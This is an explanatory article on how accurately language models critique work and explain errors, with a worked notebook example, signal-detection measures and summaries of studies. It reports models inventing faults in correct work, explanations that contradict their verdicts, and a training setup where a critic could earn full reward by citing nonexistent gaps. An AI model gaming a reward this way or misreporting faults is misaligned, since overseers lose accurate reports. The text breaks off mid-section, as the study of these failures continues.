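# The reliability and prompt sensitivity of language models' self-critiques and error explanations

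## What a critique contains and how each part can be wrong

People use language models to solve problems and write code, and increasingly to check such work too. A critique is a model's written assessment of whether a proposed solution is wrong, where it goes wrong, why, and how to repair it. It is a self-critique if the model is assessing its own output, and a cross-critique if the output came from another model or a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs where one model now audits another. Organisations use models this way largely because models produce work far faster than people can check it.

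A critique has up to four parts. The verdict is the yes-or-no answer to whether the work contains an error. The location is the step, line or sentence at fault. The error explanation describes the error and its cause, and the proposed fix replaces the faulty part. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. They can also change when someone rewords the request in a way that should make no difference, which is called prompt sensitivity.

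Take a small invented problem. A shop sells notebooks at $5 each and takes 25% off the price of all of them when a customer buys ten or more. Delivery costs $4, with no discount. Maya orders twelve notebooks. How much does she pay? Here is a proposed solution:

1. Twelve notebooks cost 12 × 5 = $60.
2. The discount is 25% of $60, which is 60 ÷ 5 = $12.
3. The notebooks therefore cost 60 − 12 = $48.
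4. With delivery, Maya pays 48 + 4 = $52.

Only step 2 contains a fault. A discount of 25% is a quarter, so the division should be 60 ÷ 4 = $15, and Maya should pay $49. The wrong total is the symptom and the wrong divisor is the root cause; steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from a bad number. Four critiques that a model might write, the last of them about a corrected version of the solution, fail in different places:

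| Work under review | Critique | Verdict | Location | Explanation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solution | Step 2 is wrong. 25% is a quarter, so the discount is 60 ÷ 4 = $15 and Maya pays $49. | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Faulty solution | Step 2 is wrong. Only the two notebooks beyond the tenth earn the discount, so it is $2.50 and Maya pays $61.50. | Right | Right | Wrong cause | Wrong |
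| Faulty solution | Step 3 is wrong. A quarter off $60 leaves $45, not $48, so Maya pays $49. | Right | Wrong | Symptom only | Right |
| Corrected solution ($49) | Step 4 is wrong. The 25% discount covers delivery too, so delivery costs $3 and Maya pays $48. | Wrong | Nothing to locate | Invented | Harmful |

The subtraction in step 3 is correct, but the critique that places the error there is easy to accept because it ends with the right total. A student who rechecks that step will find nothing to fix and may keep dividing by five.

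Real critiques fail in these ways too. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several exchanges in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reviews its own answers. In one, the model had to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When the researchers told it to find problems with that answer, it reported a mistake, correctly calculated the daily cost as $2.50, then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and got $37.50.

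In another example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly marked its answer as wrong and fixed it, but gave the wrong explanation of the error. Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first removed the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it allowed for the absences twice and got $18. On review it reached the right total of $24, and Huang and colleagues present the case as a successful correction. But the mistake it reported was stating that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is the figure given in the problem.

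A careful test therefore has to record the parts separately. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 model responses, and experts marked whether each one contains an error, what kind it is, and what exactly is wrong. The four kinds of error are faulty reasoning, failure to follow a stated requirement, departure from a supplied text, and false statements of fact. The researchers left out tasks where people cannot agree on the verdict, such as judging whether a summary picks out the important content. Some of the models they tested often reached a correct verdict through wrong reasoning.

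### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Verdicts are the easiest part to count. Suppose a critic reviews twenty solutions, ten faulty and ten correct.

| | Critic reports an error | Critic reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty work (10) | 8 hits | 2 missed errors |
| Correct work (10) | 3 false alarms | 7 correct passes |

A false alarm is an error reported in work that is correct, and a missed error is one that is present and goes unreported. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of faulty items that the critic flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really contain an error: 8 of 11, or 73%. The false-alarm rate is 3 of 10. (Names vary between papers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, speak of a false positive when a model accepts an invalid proof, which in the terms used here is a missed error.)

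Precision depends on what share of the solutions are faulty. Suppose the same critic reviews 100 solutions, only 10 of which are faulty. If it still flags 80% of faulty solutions and 30% of correct ones, it produces 8 hits and 27 false alarms, and its precision falls to 23%.

The table also counts a hit no matter how poor the explanation is. Chen and colleagues therefore count "right-reason hits", in which the critic rejects faulty work and names the requirement it violates. If only five of the eight hits above named the real fault, the critic would have flagged eight of the ten faulty solutions (80%) but correctly explained only five of the ten (50%).

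Hits and false alarms tend to rise together, since a more suspicious critic reports more of everything. Signal detection theory, which grew up in the experimental study of perception, separates suspicion from skill. Imagine that each solution gives the critic some amount of evidence of an error, usually more for faulty work than for correct work but with an overlap, and that the critic reports an error whenever the evidence passes a certain point. Discrimination, written d′, is how far apart faulty and correct work lie on that scale. The threshold, or criterion, written c, is where the reporting point sits relative to the middle. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

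d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(30%) is about −0.52. The critic in the table has a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about −0.16. A negative c means the critic leans towards reporting errors, and a positive c means it leans against reporting them. A more cautious critic with 60% hits and 13% false alarms has almost the same d′, about 1.38, but a c of about 0.44. A critic that flags 90% of solutions regardless of quality has a recall of 90% but a d′ of zero, because its false alarm rate is also 90%.

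Poor discrimination and a badly placed threshold need different remedies. A critic that discriminates well but has a low threshold only needs to object less readily. One that discriminates poorly needs better training or better evidence, because a stricter threshold would reduce its false alarms but make it miss more errors. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a similar case when testing how well small models' confidence separated their right factual answers from their wrong ones. Mistral-7B separated them better than Llama-3-8B (1.97 against 1.39 on a variant of d′), but its threshold was further off, and it scored worse than Llama on a standard measure of calibration.

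The formulas are a way of measuring and don't necessarily describe what happens inside a model. They assume that the evidence for faulty and for correct work has the same spread, but Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, also changed both quantities rather than just one.

Chen and colleagues show that a model's false-alarm rate can change greatly while its hit rate stays nearly constant. They gave five models restaurant recommendations to audit, some containing a planted error, along with customer reviews as evidence. They varied how detailed an account the recommending assistant gave of checking its choice, and whether each review named the restaurant it described. The hit rate stayed between 99% and 100% across the five models. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate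 on correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed, while the two Claude models' rates barely changed. Naming the restaurant on each review made these false alarms much rarer but did not eliminate them. Because z has no finite value at 100%, Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction in the formulas, but the raw rates are enough to show the practical result. A count of caught errors cannot reveal over-correction, which is finding faults in correct work and proposing fixes it does not need.

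### Explaining the fault and explaining the mistake

The word "why" in a request for a critique can refer to what is wrong with the work or to what caused the model to make the error. "Step 2 divides by five where it should divide by four" is a claim about the work, and anyone with the solution can check it. "I misread 25% as 20%" is a claim about what happened inside the model while it wrote the step. Readers can't verify that claim from the written solution, because a false belief that 25% is a fifth would also have produced the line "60 ÷ 5".

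Chen and colleagues note that a model's account of its steps need not reflect what the model did. They take this from earlier research. Their own experiment does not test it, because they generated the accounts from a template. Checking a claim about the model's internal process requires independent evidence of that process, which most users do not have, whereas checking a claim about the fault requires the work and enough knowledge of the subject.

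A fluent explanation of an error can be false even when the correction is right. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It correctly calculated the product as 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. A fixed prompt then asked for a second attempt and suggested that any error might come from "lack of understanding of the question". The model had understood the question and made its mistake in the division. On the second attempt it rewrote the whole derivation and got 3, but did not mention where the first attempt had gone wrong. A successful correction is therefore not by itself evidence that a model can say what its mistake was.

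The gap between describing an error and explaining its cause is even wider when the error was planted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models often recovered, sometimes silently and sometimes with an explicit acknowledgement of the error. Such an acknowledgement may describe the error accurately, but any explanation of how the model came to make it would be false, because the researchers had put it there.

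### From self-improvement to trained self-checking

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, wrote feedback on it, and used the feedback to rewrite the answer, for up to four rounds and with no further training. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but the gain in mathematics was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of the mathematical cases, although it had solved only about 75% of the problems, so it must have missed most of its own errors. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code and traced 33% to feedback that gave the wrong location for the error and 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

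In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt a task, learn whether it had succeeded, write a reflection on the failure, and try again with the reflection in view. They reported a gain of 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. But a program supplied the verdict between attempts by comparing the model's answer with the reference answer, so the model wrote only the explanation of its failure.

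Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without answer labels, which stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right. With the labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without them, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The labels had made it harmless for a critique to wrongly flag a correct answer, because the loop stopped before the model could change it. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models of that time could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

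The conclusion was a little too broad even for those models. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) also gave GPT-3.5 no outside feedback. Self-reflection lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.3% to 76.2% but improved its answers on TruthfulQA. Within HotpotQA, reflection helped mostly where the model's first answers were unreliable. This is to be expected, since false alarms can change fewer correct answers to wrong ones when fewer answers are correct to begin with.

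Developers later trained models to check their own work instead of only asking them to. Kumar and colleagues found that, before such training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected 4.6% of the answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong. Their training method rewards progress between the two attempts. It improved self-correction on those problems by 15.6 points, which made the second attempt better than the first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes self-verification as emerging during training on hard problems without being directly taught.

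Training a model on verdicts does not guarantee sound explanations. Shao and colleagues trained a model to list the faults in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's, so a model could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a 0 and citing a gap that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to rate whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by this rating. The second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

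## How to test whether a model's critiques are accurate

A reward for correct verdicts leaves a model free to cite gaps that do not exist, which is why Shao and colleagues had a second model check the reported faults. A test that scores only verdicts has the same weakness. Testing the explanations as well takes five steps:

1. Collect work with known errors, and correct work that matches it in subject, length and difficulty.
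2. Run the critic on every item without revealing which ones are faulty.
3. Score the verdict, the location and the explanation separately.
4. Repeat the run with several wordings of the same request.
5. Report each result with an interval that reflects the number of items.

### Collecting the items and running the critic

A tester can plant errors in correct work or collect errors that models have made on their own. With planted errors, the tester knows exactly what is wrong and can use the original version as the matching correct item. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations, which GPT-4V had written and people had checked. To create an omission, they removed a sentence that the conclusion depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they reversed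 a claim so it conflicted with an earlier one. To create a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported. A model checked each edit, and the researchers redid those that failed. Two people reviewed 120 of the altered explanations and found the intended error in 95.8% and an additional, unintended error in 3.3%.

Planted errors may come in different proportions from natural ones. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in explanations that six models wrote freely, and also the hardest kind to detect. When they simply asked a model whether an explanation contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions, 75% of contradictions and 82% of hallucinations. The model would catch 63% of errors in a test with equal numbers of each kind, but only 50% if omissions made up 60% and the other two kinds 20% each. Reporting results separately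 for each kind of error lets readers work out the average for the mix they expect.

Natural errors avoid this problem but are harder to match with correct work. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,093 model-written solutions to mathematics and science questions, about half of them with the right final answer. They asked each critic to correct the solution wherever it reported an error, then counted how many final answers were right. Including correct solutions revealed harm that a test with only faulty ones would miss. On one set of these questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct repaired 27.4% of the solutions when all of them were wrong. When half were right to begin with, only 41.4% were right after its review, compared with about 50% if it had approved everything.

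For the wrong answers in this collection, Tang and colleagues preferred the solution of the strongest model that had made a mistake, because strong models explain their reasoning in more detail. For the right answers, they preferred the weakest model's solution, because its working is harder to check. The more polished solutions therefore tend to be the wrong ones, so a critic could score higher by distrusting polished writing, or lower by trusting it, without following the reasoning.

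The prompt should ask for a critique whose parts are easy to separate. Tang and colleagues told their critics to examine the steps in order, stop at the first error, describe its nature and cause, give the number of the faulty step, and write a correction that kept the earlier steps.

### Scoring the explanation

Three critiques in the notebook example rejected the faulty solution. Call them A, which names the wrong divisor in step 2; B, which claims that only two notebooks earn the discount and ends at $61.50; and C, which blames the correct subtraction in step 3 but ends at the right total, $49. The usual ways of scoring an explanation treat them differently:

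| Way of scoring | A | B | C | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the verdict | Pass | Pass | Pass | A wrong location or cause |
| Match a labelled fault | Pass | Fail | Fail | Real faults that nobody labelled |
| Apply the critique and check the answer | Pass | Fail | Pass | A wrong reason beside a right repair |
| Check each claim | 4 of 4 true | 1 of 4 true | 2 of 3 true | Which claims matter most |
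| Have a person grade it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Whatever the person overlooks |

The easiest method is to check whether a critique correctly judges the solution right or wrong, because a program can do it. To find out whether poor critiques pass this check, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems from CriticBench, an earlier test that scores critiques by their verdicts. Graduate students in scientific and technical subjects then compared the critiques with reference solutions. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all the critiques had a right verdict and a poor analysis. These either rejected a faulty solution without finding its real error or approved a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps was wrong. So about 32% of the critiques with right verdicts (26.0 out of 81.3) had poor analyses.

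We learn less from the same check when a critique's verdict is wrong. In those cases, the students had to decide only whether the analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that approved a faulty solution and praised every step would count as high-quality. Under this rule, they rated 14.6% of all the critiques as high-quality despite a wrong verdict.

A model can reach the right verdict on an answer without seeing the work behind it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) showed GPT-5.4 each geometry problem with a proposed answer but none of the working. In 125 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer the better verdict 85 times and gave both the same verdict 26 times. The model had to work on the problems itself, so its success doesn't show that it could find an error in someone else's reasoning.

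Checking a critique against a labelled fault takes more preparation. Someone must write down where each error is and what causes it, and a grader then decides whether the critique describes the same fault. If the label gives only the step number, the grader would pass critique B, which points to the right step for the wrong reason. Labels can also miss errors, and a critic that reports an unlabelled error will seem to be wrong. A person who reads the critique can catch such cases, and Kamoi and colleagues graded the explanations in their study by hand.

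Tang and colleagues instead score critiques by the share of items whose final answer is right after the model has written a critique and a correction. This method catches many empty critiques, because a model that rejects a solution without understanding the fault will often fail to correct it. But it passes critique C, and it would pass the gift-bag critique from Huang and colleagues for the same reason. It also fails a model that describes the fault perfectly but then makes an arithmetic slip in the correction.

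A more serious weakness is that a model can ignore its own critique and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues worded their request to discourage this. They also had another model look for corrections that came before the critique or sidestepped the error identified in the critique. Experts read 100 sampled critiques and found that 98% followed the required form, so the researchers left the other model's check optional.

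A model can write a step-by-step critique before its answer and still find the answer without using the critique. A better control would give the critique to a second model and compare that model's corrections with and without it. If the second model did equally well without the critique, the critique contributed nothing to the repair.

Splitting a critique into single claims allows partial credit. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes MetaCritique, a method that uses a model to split the critique and then calculates precision and recall over claims instead of whole items. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true. Recall is the share of a reference critique's claims that the tested critique covers.

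Critique C contains three claims: that step 3 is wrong, that a quarter off $60 leaves $45, and that Maya pays $49. The last two are true, so its precision is 67%. Suppose the reference critique also contains three claims: that the error is in step 2, that the divisor should be four, and that Maya pays $49. C includes only the last of these, so its recall is 33%. Precision and recall are usually combined by taking their harmonic mean, which for C is 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ (0.67 + 0.33) = 0.44. Critique B gets 0.29 by the same calculation. Because every claim counts equally, C scores higher than B even though its account of the error is false. Adding true but trivial remarks can also raise a critique's precision.

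*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scoring a critique's correctness separately from its strength. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects without an answer key, such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Centrality is how much weaker the argument would be if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying centrality by strength gives how far the critique refutes the whole argument.

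A critique that accurately points out a trivial slip can have a correctness of 1 and a product close to 0. Adding false remarks to a decisive objection lowers a critique's correctness but not its strength. Cooper and colleagues use only the product to compare raters, because raters often could not tell whether a critique attacked a central claim weakly or a minor one strongly.

One item in the dataset is about whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it at most 0.2 for correctness and at most 0.1 for strength, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique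 is that the second premise hides a moral claim, and the same experts gave it full marks on both scales. Both critiques reject the argument, so a test that compared only their verdicts would not distinguish them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests treat a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Tang and colleagues describe a small model that was asked how many digits follow the decimal point when 1/2¹⁰ is written as a decimal. It got the right answer, 10, by "multiplying the base by the number of digits in the base", which is not a valid method. A critic that rejected this solution would be right about the reasoning, but a test that checks only the final answer would count the rejection as a false alarm.

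Yue and Qu found many such cases in difficult geometry problems. They had a small model, an adapted version of Qwen2.5-7B, write 16 solutions to each problem. For 195 problems where at least one of these answers was right, they selected one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 judged each solution separately, without being given the right answer, and labelled it supported, refuted or uncertain. It labelled as refuted all 195 solutions with wrong answers and 181 of the 195 with right answers. Of the other 14, it labelled 12 supported and two uncertain. The faults it reported most often were invented relations, such as parallel lines not stated in the problem, and theorems used without showing that their conditions held.

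Scored against the answer key, this critic has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 93%, which would make it nearly useless. But if its objections are sound, most of those false alarms are correct verdicts on solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Human reviewers examined 20 verdicts, on the 12 supported solutions and on eight that the researchers drew at random from the confident refutations, and agreed with all of them.

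With a sample of only eight, even complete agreement leaves a 95% interval that reaches down to about 68% for the share of confident refutations that people would accept. Yue and Qu note that about 12% of the refutations involve details, such as the orientation of a figure, that the written description did not fully settle, so the critic may have been too strict there. The 181 refutations concern a small model's work on hard problems, so we can't infer from them how often stronger models reach right answers through bad reasoning.

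To measure explanations, a tester needs labels for the reasoning as well as the answer. For items that count as correct, someone has to read the whole derivation. Park and colleagues did so for all 800 of their unaltered explanations and replaced any that failed.

### Choosing and checking the grader

People are the usual standard for grading explanations, but they miss many errors. Park and colleagues showed 800 online workers one explanation each and asked whether it contained an error. The workers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with hallucinations, but in only 39% of those with omissions. They also reported errors in 4% of the unaltered explanations whose conclusion matched the label in the original dataset, and in 27% of those whose conclusion did not. Confident wording made errors harder to notice. The workers detected 41% of errors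 when the wording was confident and 50% when it was hedged.

These workers were judging moral reasoning, not critiques, but a confidently worded critique with the right verdict could mislead a grader in the same ways. Hiding the verdict, where possible, while the grader assesses the explanation removes one source of bias.

Expert raters also disagree with each other. Cooper and colleagues had their raters score 52 critiques independently and then discuss their differences in meetings that took seven to eight hours. On a combined measure from 0 to 1, the raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Many of the large disagreements arose because raters had read the argument or the critique differently. Disputes about correctness were usually easy to settle, and often arose because raters had estimated the proportion of true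 statements by eye.

GPT-5 came closest to the experts among the models that Cooper and colleagues tried as graders, but it still differed from the final average by 0.17 on these critiques. Measured by squared error in the overall score, only a few leading models beat a grader that gave every critique the dataset's average. Model graders can also make the same mistake as the critique they grade. For example, Claude Opus 4 accepted the mistaken claim that Aunt Dahlia's belief puts an "ought" into the first premise, and gave that critique 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 for strength.

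The instructions given to a model grader can change its results greatly. Park and colleagues tried three versions on their explanations with planted errors. The general version asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Another defined the three kinds of error and asked which of them, if any, was present. The last also told the grader to check whether a necessary premise was missing. In the table, d′ and c are calculated for omissions from the published rates:

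| Instructions | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| With definitions and a search for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The definitions made the grader much better at telling explanations with omissions from sound ones, without raising more false alarms. Telling it to search for missing premises mainly lowered its threshold for objecting. It caught a few more omissions but objected to half of the sound explanations, and it became worse at detecting the other two kinds of error. A tester who looked only at the omissions caught would choose the instruction to search. Park and colleagues also point out that such instructions help most when the tester already suspects a particular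 kind of error, so they don't help with errors that nobody has anticipated.

Running the same model several times does not solve the problem. Park and colleagues repeated their detection test five times on 50 explanations of each kind. The model caught every contradiction every time, but it caught omissions in only 28.4% of the attempts. If each attempt had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five attempts would catch 81% of the omissions at least once, but they caught only 42%. The model repeatedly missed many of the same omissions, so a vote among repeated attempts would miss them too.

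The safest way to use a model grader is to have people grade a random sample of the critiques first. The tester can then measure the grader's missed errors and false alarms on that sample and fix its instructions for the rest of the test. Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both could be wrong in the same way. Omissions, for example, were the hardest kind of error for all six models that Park and colleagues tested.

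### Repeating the run and reporting the uncertainty

The tester keeps the items and the grader fixed and runs the critic again with several wordings of the same request. If the grader's instructions changed at the same time, nobody could tell whether a different score came from the critic or from the grader. The results should include the score for each wording, because an average can hide one that works badly. A tester who picks the best wording after seeing the scores needs to test it again on new items, since its high score may be partly luck.

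Small tests leave a wide range of possible results. Suppose a critic explains 15 of 20 errors accurately. The observed rate is 75%, but another 20 errors might have given a different figure. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty: over many repeated tests, intervals constructed in this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

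[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, this becomes (0.846 ± 0.213) ÷ 1.192, or about 53% to 89%. The critic might explain barely half of all such errors or nearly nine in ten. With 150 accurate explanations out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%.

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when every item succeeds, so 20 successes out of 20 would yield exactly 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%, and Yue and Qu report that lower limit for their 20 human checks. Tang and colleagues' human check, which found that 32% of passing critiques were poor, is also imprecise. If each of the 100 problems produced one critique, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 23% to 43%.

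If 20 items are each tested under five wordings, the 100 results are not independent, because an item that is hard under one wording will often be hard under the others. Yue and Qu handle a similar dependence by resampling whole geometry problems. They draw problems at random from their set, with replacement, keep all the results for each problem together, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

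Comparing two wordings on the same items requires a different calculation, because only the items whose result changes can show a difference. Suppose one wording produces 15 accurate explanations out of 20 and another produces 11, with six items explained accurately only under the first wording and two only under the second. If the wording made no difference, each of these eight items would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as six to two would then happen about 29% of the time, so the first wording's lead of 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

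## How often error explanations are right

In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues ran an early test of language models' verdicts on whether a response contained an error, and of their explanations. The test used a dataset called ReaLMistake, which contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks. The first task was to write a mathematics problem and its solution under several constraints, such as using only whole numbers. The second was to check every piece of information in a claim against a supplied text. The third was to answer a factual question, or to call it unanswerable if it contained a factual mistake. Just over 62% of GPT-4's responses and about 80% of Llama 2's contained an error.

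Twelve models then judged the responses. The table shows the share of GPT-4's faulty responses that three of them flagged, averaged over four versions of the request, beside the share that experts flagged in a sample of 35 responses per task:

| Critic | Writing problems | Checking claims | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36% | 39% | 26% |
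| Llama 2 70B | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Experts | 82% | 96% | 86% |

Llama 2 objected to most of the responses, including many correct ones, which makes it look like the best critic here. When it checked responses about claims, 62% of the ones it flagged contained an error, compared with 63% of all the responses, so it would have done as well by flagging at random. GPT-4 rarely objected on that task, but 95% of its objections were right. The more capable of the twelve models generally had higher precision and lower recall. GPT-4 also caught many more of the errors in Llama 2's responses, between 55% and 87% depending on the task.

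Kamoi and colleagues graded the explanations by reading five critics' output on 20 GPT-4 responses per task. They separated right verdicts with sound reasons from those with wrong, incomplete or missing reasons. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave fairly good explanations, though both made mistakes, especially on the mathematics problems. The three open-weight models often gave wrong reasons for right verdicts, and they also reported faults in correct responses.

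Twenty responses per task are enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it precisely. All twelve models came out by March 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since, so we can infer little about today's critics from the recall figures.

### Symptoms and root causes in code

Explanations of errors in code are easier to grade because a tester can plant a bug and record both what it does and what causes it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of over 700 small programming tasks from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They labelled each bug with a symptom, such as wrong output, a crash or an infinite loop, and with one of six causes: missing logic, excess logic, or misuse of an operator, a variable, a value or a function.

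Five models read each requirement with one program at a time and had no tests to run. In the fullest of three versions of the request, they had to say whether the program met the requirement, explain any failure and fix it. GPT-4o then compared the explanations with the labels. These are the results for buggy programs that the models rightly rejected:

| Model | Symptom matched: HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs | Cause matched: HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
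|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 100% | 59% | 71% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 93% | 92% | 65% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 96% | 91% | 52% | 67% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% | 100% | 44% | 52% | 42% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 97% | 95% | 96% | 50% | 66% | 58% |

Every model matched the symptom in more than 91% of cases, but matched the category of the cause in only 38% to 75%. The QuixBugs figures are the least certain because that collection has only 40 buggy programs. Gemini's 38% is consistent with 13 matches out of 34, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 55%.

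Jin and Chen illustrate the gap with a function from MBPP called count_Digit, which counts the digits in a whole number. The usual method is to remove the last digit repeatedly, adding one to a counter each time, until the number reaches 0. In the buggy version, the loop runs until the number is 12. Given 12345, it removes only three digits and returns 3 instead of 5.

The model's explanation pointed to this condition and stated that the loop should continue until the number becomes 0, but it described the problem as missing digit-counting logic. Jin and Chen had labelled the cause as misuse of a value, since the program has 12 where it needs 0, so the explanation counted as a mismatch. A programmer who read the explanation would still know which line to change and what to put there.

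The model's description of the symptom counted as correct, although it is probably the worse part of the explanation. The model claimed that the loop also stops too early for 11223305 and 4123459. But if the function removes digits by whole-number division, as such functions normally do, neither number ever becomes 12. The first shrinks to 112, 11, 1 and then 0, where it stays, so the loop never ends. The model predicted that the program would return a wrong count, but it would hang.

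The two scores are therefore only rough measures of how accurate an explanation is. There are only a few symptom labels, and a critic that writes "this returns the wrong result" will match the most common kind of failure without understanding the bug. The cause labels are more specific, and two people could reasonably assign different ones to the same bug. So the share of useful explanations could be higher than the cause scores suggest, although we can't tell from one example by how much.

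The results for different kinds of bug support the same conclusion. Explanations matched the category for 81% of the bugs that Jin and Chen labelled as missing logic. For excess logic, 55% of explanations named a different category, and for misused operators the matches and mismatches were nearly equal. Omissions may be easier to diagnose in short programs. But a critic can also describe almost any bug as something missing, as the count_Digit explanation did, and a critic that often did this would score well on missing logic without being better at diagnosing it. Few explanations left out the cause altogether, with the highest rate being 7%, for misused operators.

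GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the five models, so it graded its own explanations. This matters more for comparisons between models than for the gap between symptom and cause, which appears in all five.

### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

An explanation can also argue against the verdict it comes with. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o look for such contradictions without judging the code itself. They found them in both directions:

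| Model | Contradictions | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | Rejects the program, but the explanation supports it (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Accepts the program, but the explanation reports a fault (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Accepts the program, but the explanation reports a fault (73%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | Accepts the program, but the explanation reports a fault (72%) |

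Claude Sonnet 4.5's contradictions were more evenly divided. Each model reviewed more than 1,400 programs under two requests that asked for reasons, so the counts in the table are a few per cent of each model's reviews.

Reading only the verdict can be misleading, because Gemini sometimes answers "yes" when its explanation reports a fault in the program, and GPT-4o sometimes answers "no" when its explanation says why the program works. A reader who doesn't know the right answer can still catch both cases by checking whether the explanation supports the verdict. This check won't catch a false explanation that is consistent with the verdict.

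### What invented errors look like

When a critic rejects correct work, there is no error for its explanation to identify. In Jin and Chen's experiment, models rejected between 23% and 92% of the correct programs, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. They sorted 4,190 explanations of these false alarms by the main reason given, and four kinds of reason accounted for 87% of them.

To see how they differ, suppose the requirement is to return the sum of the prices in a list, and the program correctly adds them one at a time from first to last. The objections in this table are invented, but the shares are Jin and Chen's:

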